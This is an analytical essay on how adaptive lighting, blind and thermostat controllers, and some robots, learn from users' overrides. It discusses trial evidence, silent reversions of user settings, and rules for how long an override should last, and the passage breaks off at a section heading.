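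The cap makes brighter settings harder to teach because they use more electricity, not because of uncertainty about the user. The starting value is also meant to save electricity. A new controller began at half of *E*sys, about 165 lux in the average office, which Guillemin admitted was probably too low. Users who found it too dark would react, and the controller would gradually raise the setpoint to the lowest level they accepted. If it had started too high, they might never have complained. After the three-minute pause, the lamps moved to the new setpoint in steps of 2% of their power, which occupants did not notice, according to Morel.

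### Which blind wishes count

The right position for a blind depends on the season, the brightness and where the sun is, so a single setpoint can't describe what someone wants. Guillemin's blind controller had 18 rules, ten to prevent glare and eight to regulate light and solar heat. Each rule gave a position between 0 (closed) and 1 (open), such as 0.6 on a bright winter day. The controller calculated one position from the glare rules and one from the others, and used the lower of the two.

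When a user moved the blind, automatic control stopped for about an hour. The controller recorded the chosen position and the conditions at the time, and learned from the record overnight. It used a genetic algorithm, a search method that starts with a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. Each candidate *c* was a full set of adjustments to the 18 rules, with the score

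fitness(*c*) = 1 / [ Σⱼ (*α*ⱼ(*c*) − *α*ⱼ(old))² + 20 Σₖ (*α*ₖ(*c*) − *α*ₖ(wish))² / √*n*ₖ ],

where *α* is a blind position. The first sum compares the candidate with the existing controller in 110 reference conditions, so it penalises needless change. The second compares it with the user's recent wishes, and *n*ₖ is the age of a wish in nights. The factor of 20 means that five new wishes count for about as much as all 110 reference conditions. By its ninth night a wish has a third of its original weight, and after the tenth the controller deletes it, but by then it has usually altered the rules, and the first sum protects those alterations too.

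Guillemin tested the method on simulated wishes before using it with people. When a simulated user wanted the blind fully closed and half open in identical conditions on the same day, the controller settled on 0.27, close to the average. Raising the factor from 20 to 200 did not improve its learning. At 200, 40% of the runs in a difficult test case produced a solution that also changed the blind in conditions the user had not mentioned.

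Another simulation reproduced the problem of learning too broadly. A simulated user wanted the blind at 0.2 all winter and 0.8 all summer. After 27 wishes, all in winter, the controller had begun lowering the blind in some summer conditions too. Guillemin pointed out that, at that stage, the user could quite plausibly have wanted the same position all year. The controller corrected its summer settings only when the user began overriding it in summer.

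Before the nightly search, a filter checked for user wishes that would waste energy, either by opening the blind wide in strong summer light, which overheats the room, or by closing it in strong winter light, which blocks heat from the sun. The filter shifted such a wish by up to 0.25 in the direction that saves energy, unless the user had expressed a similar one in the previous ten days.

Guillemin gives two examples in which the existing rules put the blind at 0.57. One user opens it to 0.90. The filter reduces this to 0.65, and after the night's search the controller chooses 0.61 in those conditions. Another user opens it only to 0.70. The filter would reduce this to 0.49, which is below the existing setting, so it records 0.57 instead. This small correction has no effect the first time, but the controller stores it and would give a second one more weight.

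Guillemin and Molteni (2002), in *An energy-efficient controller for shading devices self-adapting to the user wishes*, describe the filter as preventing the controller from learning energetically bad wishes, but it only delays learning them until the user repeats them. Google's rule also waits for two similar changes, whereas Guillemin and Molteni's controller required a repeat only when the change would waste a lot of energy. That is a reasonable way to use repetition, since a mistake that wastes little energy matters less. However, it also means that some users have to repeat a change when others, who are no more sure of what they want, do not.

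### The trial in Lausanne

Guillemin tested the controller in the laboratory's office building from June 2002 to the end of February 2003, in 14 rooms with 23 users. In each season (summer, autumn and winter), every room had each of three systems for a month: manual control, automatic control that did not adapt to the user, and the adaptive controller. The order was random, and Guillemin did not tell users which system they had. Every two weeks, users filled in a questionnaire on which they could choose to keep the current system or return to manual control.

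After two weeks, users rejected the non-adaptive system in 20% of their answers and the adaptive one in 13%. After four weeks, the figures were 25% and 5%. Both systems used 26% less energy than manual control, so learning from the users did not reduce the energy savings.

The result is encouraging but rests on very few answers. The percentages are shares of questionnaires, with ten rejections out of 40 for the non-adaptive system and two out of 42 for the adaptive one. Even if each answer had come from a different person, the 95% ranges would be wide, roughly 14% to 40% and 1% to 16%. But each person could answer up to three times about each system, once per season, so as few as four people could have produced the ten rejections. The 23 users could have given up to 69 answers per system, and nobody knows what the missing ones would have shown.

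Guillemin reports a chi-squared value of 11.36, above the 5.99 needed for significance at the 5% level. Recalculating it from the published percentages gives about 6.7. That is still above the threshold, but the test assumes independent answers, and these were not independent. The users also worked in a solar energy laboratory and were colleagues of the experimenter, so they may have been unusually patient with automatic blinds.

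The two automatic systems also differed in ways other than learning. To make the non-adaptive one acceptable to more people, Guillemin gave it a fixed lighting setpoint of 400 lux and had it wait two hours after a blind override instead of one. The higher setpoint seems to have backfired, since users switched the lamps off more often. Guillemin attributes the adaptive system's advantage in lighting interactions to its lower setpoint rather than to learning. The difference in setpoints may also explain some of the gap in rejections.

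The blinds provide better evidence of learning. In winter and summer, users of the adaptive system at first moved the blinds more often than users of the non-adaptive one, then less often in the second half of the month. The improvement took one or two weeks to appear. Users' impressions are less reliable evidence. In 55% of answers about the adaptive blinds, users judged that the system had largely or completely adapted to their wishes, but they judged the same in 35% of answers about the blinds that could not adapt.

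In autumn the learning did not settle. Guillemin had removed the rules for the middle of the year to save energy, so the controller could respond to an autumn override only by changing its rules for summer and winter. The lighting setpoint also kept rising through the month.

The workshop was a clearer failure. Up to ten people used it occasionally. Some worked at computers and wanted the room dark, while others did precision work that needed bright light, and the controller found no compromise. When one person switched off the lamps on the way out and another came in straight afterwards, the sensor registered continuous occupancy, so the controller treated the switch-off as a request for darkness. After nightfall the controller records such a request as 0 lux, so under the averaging rule a single misreading halves the setpoint. A three-person office of the same size gave good results, which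 suggests that the workshop's irregular use caused the failure, not its shape. Guillemin concluded that adaptive control is probably unsuitable for libraries, corridors and other public spaces.

At the end, 21 of the 23 users asked to keep the adaptive system. One of the two who preferred manual control was in the workshop.

A few years later, another doctoral student in the laboratory, Lindelöf (2007), took the idea of evidence further in *Bayesian Optimization of Visual Comfort*, which compares the method to a spam filter that learns from the messages a user moves to the junk folder and those the user leaves alone. The controller treats the light just before each override of the blinds or lamps as uncomfortable and the light just after it as comfortable. From these examples it estimates the probability that the user would find any given distribution of light in the room uncomfortable, and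 it acts when it can reduce that probability substantially. This avoids Guillemin's halfway compromise, because both 200 and 400 lux can be comfortable. In one occupied office, the rate of overrides fell by half, though one office is too few to generalise from.

### Nest's Enhanced Auto-Schedule

The 2014 redesign of schedule learning in the Nest, a mass-market thermostat, treats overrides as evidence of what the user prefers. Nest Labs describes every use of the dial as a way for users to communicate the temperature they prefer at a given time and day. The algorithm is designed to pick out the consistent and intentional changes from the whole history of adjustments.

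In trials before the first Nest went on sale, one version of the thermostat lowered the temperature to a value the user had never chosen, and people disliked it. Another version came with a ready-made schedule, and people fought it so hard that they used more energy than if they had started with no schedule. Nest Labs therefore decided that the schedule should start blank and contain only temperatures the user had selected. Guillemin's rule constantly breaks this principle, since an average of 200 and 400 is a level nobody asked for.

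Like Guillemin's rule, the redesigned algorithm favors saving energy. Nest Labs states that learning will not work against a user who prefers a more comfortable, less efficient temperature. But the new algorithm gives more weight than the old one did to a change to a more efficient temperature. Turning the dial up and turning it down can therefore affect the schedule differently, even when both changes are equally deliberate. The company does not publish the weight, so a user cannot find out how large the difference is.

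To estimate the savings, Nest Labs ran both algorithms on four weeks of recorded dial turns from real homes. It chose homes where people had switched off Auto-Schedule soon after installation, because in other homes many turns would have been reactions to the schedule itself. Compared with a thermostat held at a constant comfortable temperature, the old algorithm would have saved 17.0% on cooling and 13.9% on heating, and the new one 23.1% and 19.5%. Because these homes weren't running the new algorithm's schedule, the estimates don't account for how people would have reacted to it, and some might have turned the dial straight back.

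The field trial deals with that objection better. Nest Labs recruited users for six weeks in late summer and told all of them they were getting a new version of Auto-Schedule, but half kept the old algorithm. The group with the new one changed the temperature 8% less often (30.74 times per user versus 33.31) and edited the schedule 31% less often (1.16 times versus 1.69).

The larger percentage amounts to about one fewer edit for every two users over six weeks. Nest Labs doesn't report how many people took part or how much they varied, so we can't tell whether chance could explain the difference. The trial tested the whole redesign at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the extra weight on efficient changes. It also ran within a single season, so it can't show whether the schedule now adapts faster when the season changes.

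When Nest Labs surveyed the participants, 46% of those with the new algorithm preferred it to their previous one, but so did 36% of the placebo group, who had never received it. Together with the 35% in Lausanne, this suggests that people who expect a system to learn will often believe that it has. Satisfaction surveys without a comparison group are therefore weak evidence of whether overrides are having any effect.

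### A hand on a robot's arm

Robotics researchers have faced the same choice with physical corrections. For example, a person might push down on a robot arm that is carrying a cup of coffee over a table. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) reports that robots have conventionally treated such a push as a disturbance. The better ones yield safely while the person is pushing, then return to their original path when the person lets go. DELTA likewise let a user move a blind and then reversed the change, but took an hour to do so.

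The alternative is to treat the push as an observation of what the person wants the robot to do. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues worked this out in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017). Suppose that each path *ξ* has a cost *θ* · Φ(*ξ*). Here Φ(*ξ*) is a list of measurable features of the path, such as the cup's height above the table and its closeness to a laptop, and *θ* is a list of weights for how much the person minds each one. The person knows *θ*, at least implicitly, and the robot doesn't. When the person pushes, the robot compares the path it had planned, *ξ*R, with the path that the push implies, *ξ*H, and revises its estimate:

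*θ*new = *θ*old − *a* [ Φ(*ξ*H) − Φ(*ξ*R) ],

where *a* sets the speed of learning. If the planned path averages 30 cm above the table and the push implies 20 cm, the difference in height is −10. With *a* at 0.05, the weight on height rises by 0.5. High paths now cost more, so the robot keeps the cup low for the rest of the journey, including places where nobody pushed it.

That last step separates this method from Guillemin's lighting rule, which learned a value. The robot learns a reason that it can apply in new situations, so a wrong reason does more damage. A person who pushes the arm down may accidentally tilt the cup, and the formula would then adjust the weight on tilting too. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning, and they report that the robot learns more efficiently when the method limits it. One remedy, which Bajcsy and colleagues had proposed in 2018, is to let each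 correction change the weight of only one feature.

Considering several corrections together can also help. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) note that earlier methods either learned from each push separately or waited until the task was over. Their method interprets the pushes as a sequence during the task, and allows that someone may accept a poor position now to reach a better one later. People were best able to convey what they wanted with this method. A similar method could help a thermostat interpret the changes made by someone who turns the dial to 25 °C to warm the room quickly and then back to 22 °C.

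*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) continues this line of research, using changes someone makes to the surroundings as the signal instead of pushes on the robot. These changes are closer to turning a dial or pulling a blind cord.

### When the learner should not obey literally

If overrides are imperfect evidence, a system might serve its user better by sometimes departing from them. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes this argument formally. It compares a robot that carries out each order literally with one that infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far and acts on those. If people always ordered exactly what was best for them, no robot could do better than the obedient one. But people make mistakes, and the paper proves that a robot can then do better by inferring their preferences than by obeying.

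For example, suppose someone is most comfortable at 22 °C but tends to miss by about 1 °C when turning the dial. A thermostat that averages four settings will usually be closer to 22 °C than one that follows the latest setting exactly, because independent errors partly cancel out, reducing the typical error from 1 °C to half a degree.

The argument depends on the system correctly modeling what the person cares about. Suppose instead that this person wants 20 °C on ordinary evenings and 23 °C when a guest is there, and that guests come half the time. A thermostat that doesn't account for guests will eventually settle on 21.5 °C, which is wrong by 1.5 °C every evening, and more data only narrow its estimate around that value. Literal obedience, with its error of 1 °C, is now the better policy. Milli and colleagues found the same weakness in their own setting when the robot's model lacked features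 that mattered to the person, and they recommended erring on the side of obedience.

Guillemin's controller had already had this problem twice. It had no rules for autumn, so it treated autumn overrides as preferences about summer and winter. It also could not represent different people in the workshop, so it treated their disagreements as one person changing their mind. In both cases the overrides were reasonable, but the learner misinterpreted them because it forced them into the categories it had.

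A learner can at least try to detect that this is happening. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed a method in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification* (2020). Besides estimating the weights *θ*, the robot estimates a number *β* for how well any weights it can represent would explain the correction. In simplified form,

P(push | *θ*, *β*) ∝ exp(−*β* × cost of the push under *θ*).

When *β* is large, the push is much more likely under some values of *θ* than others. When *β* is close to zero, the push is about equally likely whatever *θ* is, so the estimate barely changes. If someone steers the arm around a vase and the robot has no feature for vases, no combination of height and laptop distance explains the movement well. The robot then infers a low *β* and barely changes its estimate. With the simpler formula, it would have drawn a false conclusion about the laptop.

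In a building, this method would have protected the workshop's setpoint from much of the drift, but it would not have given anyone there the light they wanted. A controller that discounts an override it can't explain goes back to its earlier behaviour, which looks just like DELTA to the person in the room. The override may also be hard to explain because the person wants something unusual, in which case the method discounts overrides from the users whom the default settings suit least.

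Controllers should separate carrying out an override from generalising it. Blinds, lamps and thermostats nearly always do what the user asks at the time, and the trouble starts when automatic control resumes. If an override has no cause the controller can identify, there is good reason not to apply it to other days and conditions, but that doesn't justify ending it after an hour while the person who made it is still there.

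## Reversions that users do not notice

If someone raises a blind and sees it come down an hour later, they can raise it again, which gives a learning controller a second piece of evidence. If they don't notice, they won't raise it again, and the controller won't get that evidence.

A reversion is silent if nobody tells the user about it and the user is unlikely to notice. The user counts as told only if the information reaches them in the ordinary course of using the system, so an entry in a log that nobody opens is not enough. The user counts as unlikely to notice if most people in the same situation would miss the change. For example, a thermostat that reverts to its old setting at three in the morning does so silently, even if one user happens to be awake and watching it.

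An override with an announced expiry is different because users can see when it will end. McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, gave ten English households a radiator valve that learned from their overrides. A new setpoint lasted an hour, during which the app displayed "Override active" and the end time on the main control panel. A user might still forget the end time and be surprised by a cooler room.

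A silent reversion can feel the same as a malfunction to the person in the room, but the system is usually following its rules exactly, so the reversion will happen again even when nothing is broken. A malfunction breaks those rules, as when the faulty office thermostats changed their setpoints in the middle of the night, and it ends once the system is repaired.

Sometimes the system has done nothing and the user has forgotten a setting. Yang and colleagues describe a woman with a manual thermostat who usually turned it from 64 °F (about 18 °C) back up to 70 °F (about 21 °C) when she got home in winter. Once she forgot, and she realised only after her husband had come home two days in a row and remarked on the cold.

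### Small steps

Guillemin made the controller move the lamps in 2% steps so that occupants would not notice the changes. An earlier evaluation of seven energy-efficient buildings in the United States had found that people disliked automatic lighting because it distracted them. The controller could take one step whenever a sensor reading or the clock triggered a new calculation, which happened about twice a minute. In ten minutes the lamps could therefore move through 40% of their range without a visible jump.

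The controller allowed larger steps when somebody entered or left, and when the lamps were much too dim (below the calculated level by more than half of full power). It made no such exception for lamps that were much too bright, so any dimming while a person sat at the desk was gradual.

These steps could also move the light away from a level that the user had just chosen. Suppose that the lamps give 300 lux at full power, daylight adds 100, and the setpoint is 200. Someone turns the lamps up to full, which brings the desk to 400 lux. Three minutes later the controller calculates a new setpoint. The average of the requested 400 lux and the old setpoint is 300, but the cap on increases allows only 290. If light output is roughly proportional to power, the lamps have to fall to about 63%, which takes 19 steps, or nine to ten minutes. The user would lose more than a quarter of the chosen light,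 with no single change large enough to see. This partial, silent reversion is inferred from the controller's rules, not observed in the trial.

Nothing suggests that the steps were meant to hide anything. Morel treats changes that people cannot ignore, such as lights switching on or off and blinds moving, as the most likely to disturb them. But noticing a change also lets people object to it, so a controller that removes the distraction also removes their cue to act.

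Nest Labs' *Seasonal Savings* (2013) describes a similar approach to temperature, in which a thermostat feature edits a household's schedule over two to three weeks to save energy. The feature changes the night-time temperature first, starting on the first day, and by the largest amount. Temperatures for mornings and evenings, when people are at home and awake, change later and by less. If the user adjusts the temperature during those weeks, the thermostat learns from the adjustment and sometimes slows or stops its own changes.

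In a trial during the 2013 heating season, 368 thermostats completed the process. On 262 of them, the user made no adjustment while the feature was changing a setpoint, and the average scheduled temperature fell by 1.74 °F (about 1 °C). On the other 106, the user did make an adjustment, and the average still fell by 0.97 °F (about 0.5 °C). Some of those users may have turned the heating down themselves, so the second figure doesn't show how well the feature followed users' adjustments when they wanted more warmth.

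The participants had opted in, so they knew about the drift in general, but not necessarily the setting on a given night. Lowering a temperature is a reversion only when it cancels an earlier override. For example, a household might have raised its night setting from 61 to 63 °F because someone was sleeping badly. In the homes that left the feature alone, the lowest temperature in the schedule fell by 2.8 °F on average, which would more than undo that change.

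### Delay and absence

Morel calls a control system "highly irritating" if it resets the user's wishes after a few seconds. A reversion that fast is obvious. Waiting longer is more considerate, but it makes the reversion harder to trace. After 30 or 60 minutes, the interval the DELTA blind controller used, the user is probably thinking about something else. A motorised blind still makes a noise, but a dimmer lamp or a lower setpoint doesn't, and the user may attribute the change to a passing cloud or a colleague.

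A heating reversion also takes longer to notice because a room cools slowly after the setpoint drops. The display may have shown the lower number for an hour before anyone feels cold.

Users can't see a blind move while they are out of the room. Morel's recommended wait after an override doesn't apply when the room is empty. DELTA went further and switched to a different strategy once everyone had left, positioning the blind to help the heating or cooling. This saves energy and disturbs nobody while the room is empty, but a person who opened the blind for the day and then went to lunch comes back to find it in a different position. They can recognise this as a reversion only if they remember where they left the blind.

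The second part of the radiator-valve study was designed to study cyberattacks, but it also tested how well people notice such changes. The researchers secretly lowered the system's chosen temperatures, either by feeding it false overrides or by tripling the energy price it used to pick a setpoint. Participants knew that tampering would occur, and each household could earn £10 for diagnosing each of the six attacks. One participant, Wiola, found that a learned profile was plainly wrong, but said "we hadn't noticed when it had happened because we weren't in the house".

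The false prices were the hardest to detect. They lasted five hours, after which the system returned to normal. McAreavey and colleagues scheduled the attacks for times when households expected to be at home, yet at least four of the 18 participants detected none of the price attacks. Tampering differs from reversion, but both leave the setpoint away from where the household had taught the system to put it. The participants had been warned, trained and offered money, so an ordinary user with no reason to be suspicious would probably miss more.

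### Attention that fades

Yang and colleagues returned to nine of the original households in August and September 2013, 12 to 21 months after installation, and interviewed 15 people to find out how long owners' early interest in the Nest had lasted. Many could not remember when they had last looked at the schedule or at the Energy History, a display of when the heating and cooling had run. Only two said explicitly that they still paid attention to the thermostat to save energy. P1, who had not checked either display for about a year, assumed the thermostat was doing its job. Asked why, he said it was computerised, and "it's fancy and it lights up when you put your hand near it".

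Participants sent in screenshots of their current schedule and Energy History before the interviews, and the researchers then asked them to look through both. People in four of the nine households were surprised by what their Nest was doing.

P14 left home on a Friday and saw on his phone that his Nest thermostat was in Away mode, which should have kept cooling to a minimum. He expected it to stay in that mode all weekend, but the Energy History showed that the air conditioning had run while he and his wife were gone. He trusted the Nest to save money and rarely looked at the history, so he would probably never have known without the interview.

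The Nest was also cooling P4's house at weekends, for a different reason. He switched it to Away when he left, but the Away temperature was 80 °F (about 27 °C), apparently unchanged since installation. His normal daytime setting for an empty house was 85 °F (about 29 °C), so switching to Away kept the house cooler than his usual schedule would have. In a third household, P15 and P23 believed the Nest was adjusting the temperature to suit them, but P15 then discovered that one of their two thermostats had no schedule, even though its learning feature was on.

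Of these three cases, only P14's weekend could be a silent reversion. The paper doesn't make clear whether he chose Away himself or the motion sensor triggered it, or why it ended. If he chose it, the system undid his override without his knowledge, but if a fault ended it, the case belongs with the malfunctions. P4's thermostat followed its settings, and nobody knows whether P15 and P23 ever had a schedule to lose.

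The study is stronger evidence about whether users keep checking their thermostats than about whether the thermostats undo their corrections. These owners had been keener than most, yet many had stopped checking within two years. Yang and colleagues point out that the participants would not have noticed the problems without the follow-up interviews. If researchers had only asked people whether their thermostat was working properly, they would have counted most of these households as satisfied.

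### How quickly people react

When a temperature does bother people, they can be quick to change it. Kane and Sharma measured the time between one setpoint change and the next manual one in records from 27,764 ecobee thermostats. They used the size of the manual change as a measure of discomfort. In homes with one occupant, half of the 2 °F (about 1 °C) overrides came within roughly 30 minutes, and half of the 8 °F (about 4 °C) overrides came within roughly 15. The figures for the whole dataset were almost the same.

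People may leave a thermostat alone for an hour even when the temperature is wrong. Kane and Sharma write that half of occupants will correct a 2 °F error in less than about 30 minutes, but their analysis includes only overrides that people made within two hours of the previous change, while sensors detected them at home. The figure therefore describes half of those corrections rather than half of all occupants, and it leaves out anyone who sat in a cold room all evening without touching the dial.

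The curve that they fitted to heating-season overrides makes the problem visible. It gives the median time in hours as

*T* = 0.58 × e^(−0.074*d*),

where *d* is the size of the override in °F. For *d* = 2 the result is 30 minutes. For *d* = 0 it is 35 minutes, although nobody corrects a temperature that is already right. The curve describes how fast people act, given that they act, and contains no information about how often they let a small error pass.

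People were also often replacing their own earlier setting, so the timings don't only measure reactions to automation. About a quarter of the corrections came within ten minutes, often too soon for the room temperature to have changed much. Kane and Sharma suggest that these people had predicted a scheduled change, or had seen or heard it happen. If so, some of the apparent sensitivity to temperature is a response to a display or a noisy boiler, and a quieter system would get fewer corrections for the same error.

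*Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications*, a later doctoral dissertation from the same university, Northeastern, proposes that the delay occurs because discomfort accumulates until the person acts. It calls this Thermal Frustration Theory. The rival explanations are that people act as soon as the temperature leaves their comfort zone, or a certain time after some event.

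The dissertation compared the three models on 634 thermostats, each with at least 25 manual changes. The accumulation model, fitted to each user, was better at ranking moments when an override was likely above moments when it was not. All three scored about equally on yes-or-no predictions, so the accumulation account is plausible but far from proven.

If people act only when enough discomfort has accumulated, a small error may take a long time to provoke a response, or never provoke one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person acts when accumulated discomfort reaches 60 degree-minutes, and that 5% of it fades each minute as they adapt. The fading is an extra assumption, but Kane and Sharma cite experiments in which people had fully adapted to a new temperature after two hours. With an 8 °F error, discomfort passes 60 within ten minutes. With a 2 °F error, it levels off at 2 / 0.05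 = 40 and stays there all evening. The person is less comfortable than they would like, but the thermostat records no override.

### When silence counts as approval

A controller can learn from the absence of overrides as well as from overrides. Silent reversions then become self-confirming:

1. The system undoes an override that expressed a standing preference.
2. The user doesn't notice.
3. The controller counts the lack of a new override as satisfaction.
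4. Its confidence in the old setting rises, so it is more likely to undo the next override too.

The first step happens routinely in any system that puts a time limit on overrides. The evidence for the second is good where changes are small or the user is out, and weaker elsewhere. The third is a common design choice. Mozer's house in Colorado treated an uncorrected light level as acceptable, and Nest's 2014 schedule learning also uses the absence of adjustments as a signal. The fourth step follows from the third in any controller that updates its estimate. None of these studies traced all four steps in a single home, so the full loop is still an inference about how such systems would behave.

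How strong the loop is depends on how often a dissatisfied user would act. Suppose that a system has just reverted an override and considers it equally likely that the user is satisfied or dissatisfied with the result. A satisfied user leaves the dial alone. A dissatisfied one changes it on a fraction *a* of days. After *n* days without an override, Bayes' rule gives

P(dissatisfied | *n* silent days) = (1 − *a*)ⁿ / [(1 − *a*)ⁿ + 1].

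If dissatisfied users act on 80% of days, two silent days reduce the probability of dissatisfaction from 50% to about 4%, and the controller can reasonably move on. But *a*, the daily chance that a dissatisfied user acts, is the chance of noticing multiplied by the chance of acting once one has noticed. If users act on 80% of the days when they notice, but notice on only one day in eight, *a* falls to 10%, and two silent days reduce the probability only to about 45%.

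| Days without an override | Dissatisfied users act on 80% of days | Dissatisfied users act on 10% of days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 4% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 37% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 26% |
| 30 | Almost zero | 4% |

About a month of silence from an inattentive user provides as much evidence that the user is content as two days of silence from an attentive one. If a controller assumes that a dissatisfied user has an 80% chance of noticing and objecting each day, when the true chance is 10%, then after five days of silence it will calculate that the user is almost certainly content. There is still more than a one-in-three chance that the user isn't. Collecting more data doesn't correct the mistake, because the extra data are more silence.

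Small steps make this worse because less noticeable changes lower *a*, which makes an absence of complaints less informative. A controller that treats a lack of overrides as evidence in favour of its changes loses most of that evidence by making them imperceptible.

The same reasoning applies to research that treats few overrides as success. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* rewards its controller slightly for every 15-minute step in which somebody is home and doesn't intervene. The paper acknowledges that people may not respond even when they are very uncomfortable, and puts a cap on the probability of an override to allow for this. Below the cap, the simulated occupant overrides a wrong decision with probability

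((*T* − 22) / 3)²

in each step, where *T* is the room temperature in °C. At 1 °C from the ideal this is 11%. If the controller kept making the wrong choice for four hours, the chance of at least one override would be 85%. The simulated occupant never gets used to the room or loses interest, so a lack of overrides really does indicate comfort in this simulation. It does so because the researchers wrote that link into the model. In a real home somebody would have to measure it.

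Field trials have the same problem. When overrides fell by half in Lindelöf's office, the controller may have learned what the occupant wanted, or the occupant may have stopped bothering to correct it. A comparison group helps, because boredom should affect both groups. But if one system's changes are harder to notice than the other's, that system would get fewer overrides even at the same level of comfort.

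Asking people directly avoids much of this. In the Lausanne trial, a form with three questions about current comfort appeared on users' screens twice a day and took a few seconds to fill in. Guillemin reports that comfort was slightly better with the adaptive controller than with the non-adaptive one. This is better evidence for the design than a count of overrides would be, because it didn't depend on anybody getting up to change a setting.

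### Does an unnoticed change harm anyone?

One could argue that a change nobody notices does no harm. If people feel just as comfortable at 290 lux as at 400, the building may as well save the electricity. The woman who forgot to turn up her thermostat similarly wrote in her diary that people can tolerate a wider range of temperatures than they first recognise.

Part of the answer is in her own story, because her husband did feel cold. In a shared room, the person who chose the setting may not be the one who suffers when it changes. People can also feel the effect of a reversion without knowing it happened. Someone who gets a headache in poor light or puts on a sweatshirt indoors will not correct the setting if they believe it is still in place.

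Users can also be harmed by changes they do not feel. P14 and P4 were paying to cool empty houses, which both had wanted to avoid. They were away and could not feel the difference, so they were surprised when they saw the record. Changes made in small steps can also go unnoticed. A person may be unable to tell any lamp level from the next one 2% lower and still have a clear preference between the first level and the twentieth. Failing to notice each step is therefore not evidence that they would accept the total change.

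A fairer test is whether the user would reverse the change if they knew about it. Many silent changes would pass. For example, few people would object if the lamps dimmed as the sun came out and the desk stayed equally bright, though that isn't a reversion. Some reversions would pass too, because the user no longer cares about a preference they expressed months ago.

The survey after the Seasonal Savings trial came close to applying this test. Of the 183 people who replied, 80% said they had decided to keep the new schedule, and 86% said they had felt in control the whole time. For most of them the drift probably did no harm. But 9% (about 16 people) were less comfortable than before, and half of the participants never replied. Nest Labs doesn't report how many of those 16 adjusted their thermostats during the trial. Any who didn't would have looked the same in the thermostat's records as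 people who were happy with the change.

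## How long an override should last

A controller that accepts an override also needs a rule for ending it. If users seldom check the system, this rule determines how long they keep a setting they no longer want or go without one they still want. Thermostat makers use several rules, and some let the user choose.

### The rules in use

The simplest rule keeps an override until the next scheduled change. Honeywell Home's *What is temporary hold?* calls this a temporary hold, while a permanent hold keeps the chosen temperature indefinitely. The drawback of a temporary hold is that its length depends on when the user makes the change. Suppose a schedule drops the living room to 17 °C at 22:30 and warms it again at 6:30. Someone who turns the heating up at 22:00 gets half an hour of warmth. If they turn it up again at 22:35, they get nearly eight hours, mostly while they are in bed.

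Emerson's Sensi thermostats fix half of this problem. According to the company's *Why doesn’t my thermostat go back to the schedule?*, a manual change lasts until the next scheduled setpoint or for two hours, whichever is longer. The change at 22:00 would therefore last until midnight, but the one at 22:35 would still heat the room all night.

Other thermostats can limit an override to a set number of hours. The support guide *How to Set Hold Action Duration on ecobee Thermostat* lists five settings: two hours, four hours, until the next scheduled activity, until the user changes the temperature again, or a prompt to choose at each change. A Honeywell manual describes a shorter timer for business premises under *Overriding schedules*. Someone who uses a room outside its scheduled hours gets one hour at the new temperature and can extend it up to a maximum set in the thermostat.

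On the current Nest thermostats, a hold can last up to 24 hours. Google's *Hold the temperature on your thermostat* explains that only the energy-saving Eco preset can stay on indefinitely. The Nest Thermostat E and the first three generations of the Nest Learning Thermostat have no hold feature. One workaround is to empty the schedule. Google's *Disable learning for the temperature schedule* says that a Nest with an empty schedule stays at the last temperature someone set. But the user then gives up the schedule for every other hour of the week.

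The 24-hour limit on holds makes some sense on a thermostat with a schedule. A person who wants 22 °C every evening can schedule it and use holds for exceptions such as visitors. The limit works less well for people with irregular days, who may have a lasting temperature preference but no regular hours to schedule it for.

Two more rules make sense mainly in offices. A controller can end an override when the room empties, assuming that whoever wanted it has left. It can also clear every override at midnight, so that an override lasts for the rest of the working day and the next day starts from a known state. However, someone with a standing preference then has to repeat the override every morning.

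How long a change lasts can also depend on which control the user used. *Ecobee*, a feature request on the forum of the home-automation software Home Assistant, describes a thermostat that let users choose a default hold length. The wall unit and ecobee's own app followed that setting, but version 0.86 of Home Assistant set every temperature change to end at the next scheduled transition. Someone who had chosen an indefinite hold would get a temporary one whenever they changed the temperature through Home Assistant.

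A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off in setting a timer on overrides. Suppose users set 100 overrides and want 40 of them to last one hour, 30 to last three hours, 20 to last eight hours and 10 to last permanently. Four in five users cancel an override once they no longer want it, and the rest forget.

| Rule | Overrides that end too soon | Unwanted hours from forgotten overrides |
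|---|---|---|
| One hour | 60 | 0 |
| Two hours | 60 | 8 |
| Four hours | 30 | 30 |
| Eight hours | 10 | 86 |
| 24 hours | 10 | 374 |
| Until cancelled | 0 | 2,966 in the first week |

Extending the timer from one hour to two helps nobody here, because no user wanted an override lasting between one and two hours. Only the last rule satisfies the ten people with a standing preference, and all the harm it does comes from the 18 overrides that users forgot. The best rule therefore depends on how often people forget an override, how much harm a forgotten one does, and how people react when an override ends too soon.

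### The one-or-two-hour rule

Morel's advice to wait one or two hours comes from a 2005 guide written for an International Energy Agency programme. The guide gives users "absolute priority" when they want a different setting from the automatic one, and rules out a control system that "obstinately resets the user wishes after some seconds".

The guide offers no measurements to support one or two hours. The figure is best read as an experienced engineer's judgement and a compromise between an instant reset and an override that never ends. The wait is also only half of the advice, which assumes that the controller adapts its setpoints during the override so that it resumes closer to what the user asked for.

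Morel allows the controller to take over sooner when the room is empty, but a motion sensor that misses someone at a desk could end an override within minutes.

The other exception is safety. Strong wind can damage external blinds, so the controller may roll them up whatever the user wants, and it may close an automatic window when it rains. Morel doesn't specify what should happen when the wind drops. If somebody lowered the blind against glare ten minutes before a gust, the controller could put it back where they left it or treat the override as finished. Restoring the blind respects the user's wish, but the controller can do this only if it kept a record of that wish while the blind was up.

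The guide also recommends full adaptation in homes and in offices of up to two or three people, but more limited adaptation in conference rooms, open-plan offices and busy public spaces, where one person's wish can disturb everyone else. Morel applies this to learning and gives no separate waiting time for shared rooms. The same reasoning would support a shorter waiting time in shared rooms, since the person who made the override may leave long before it ends.

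### Sixteen levels of command

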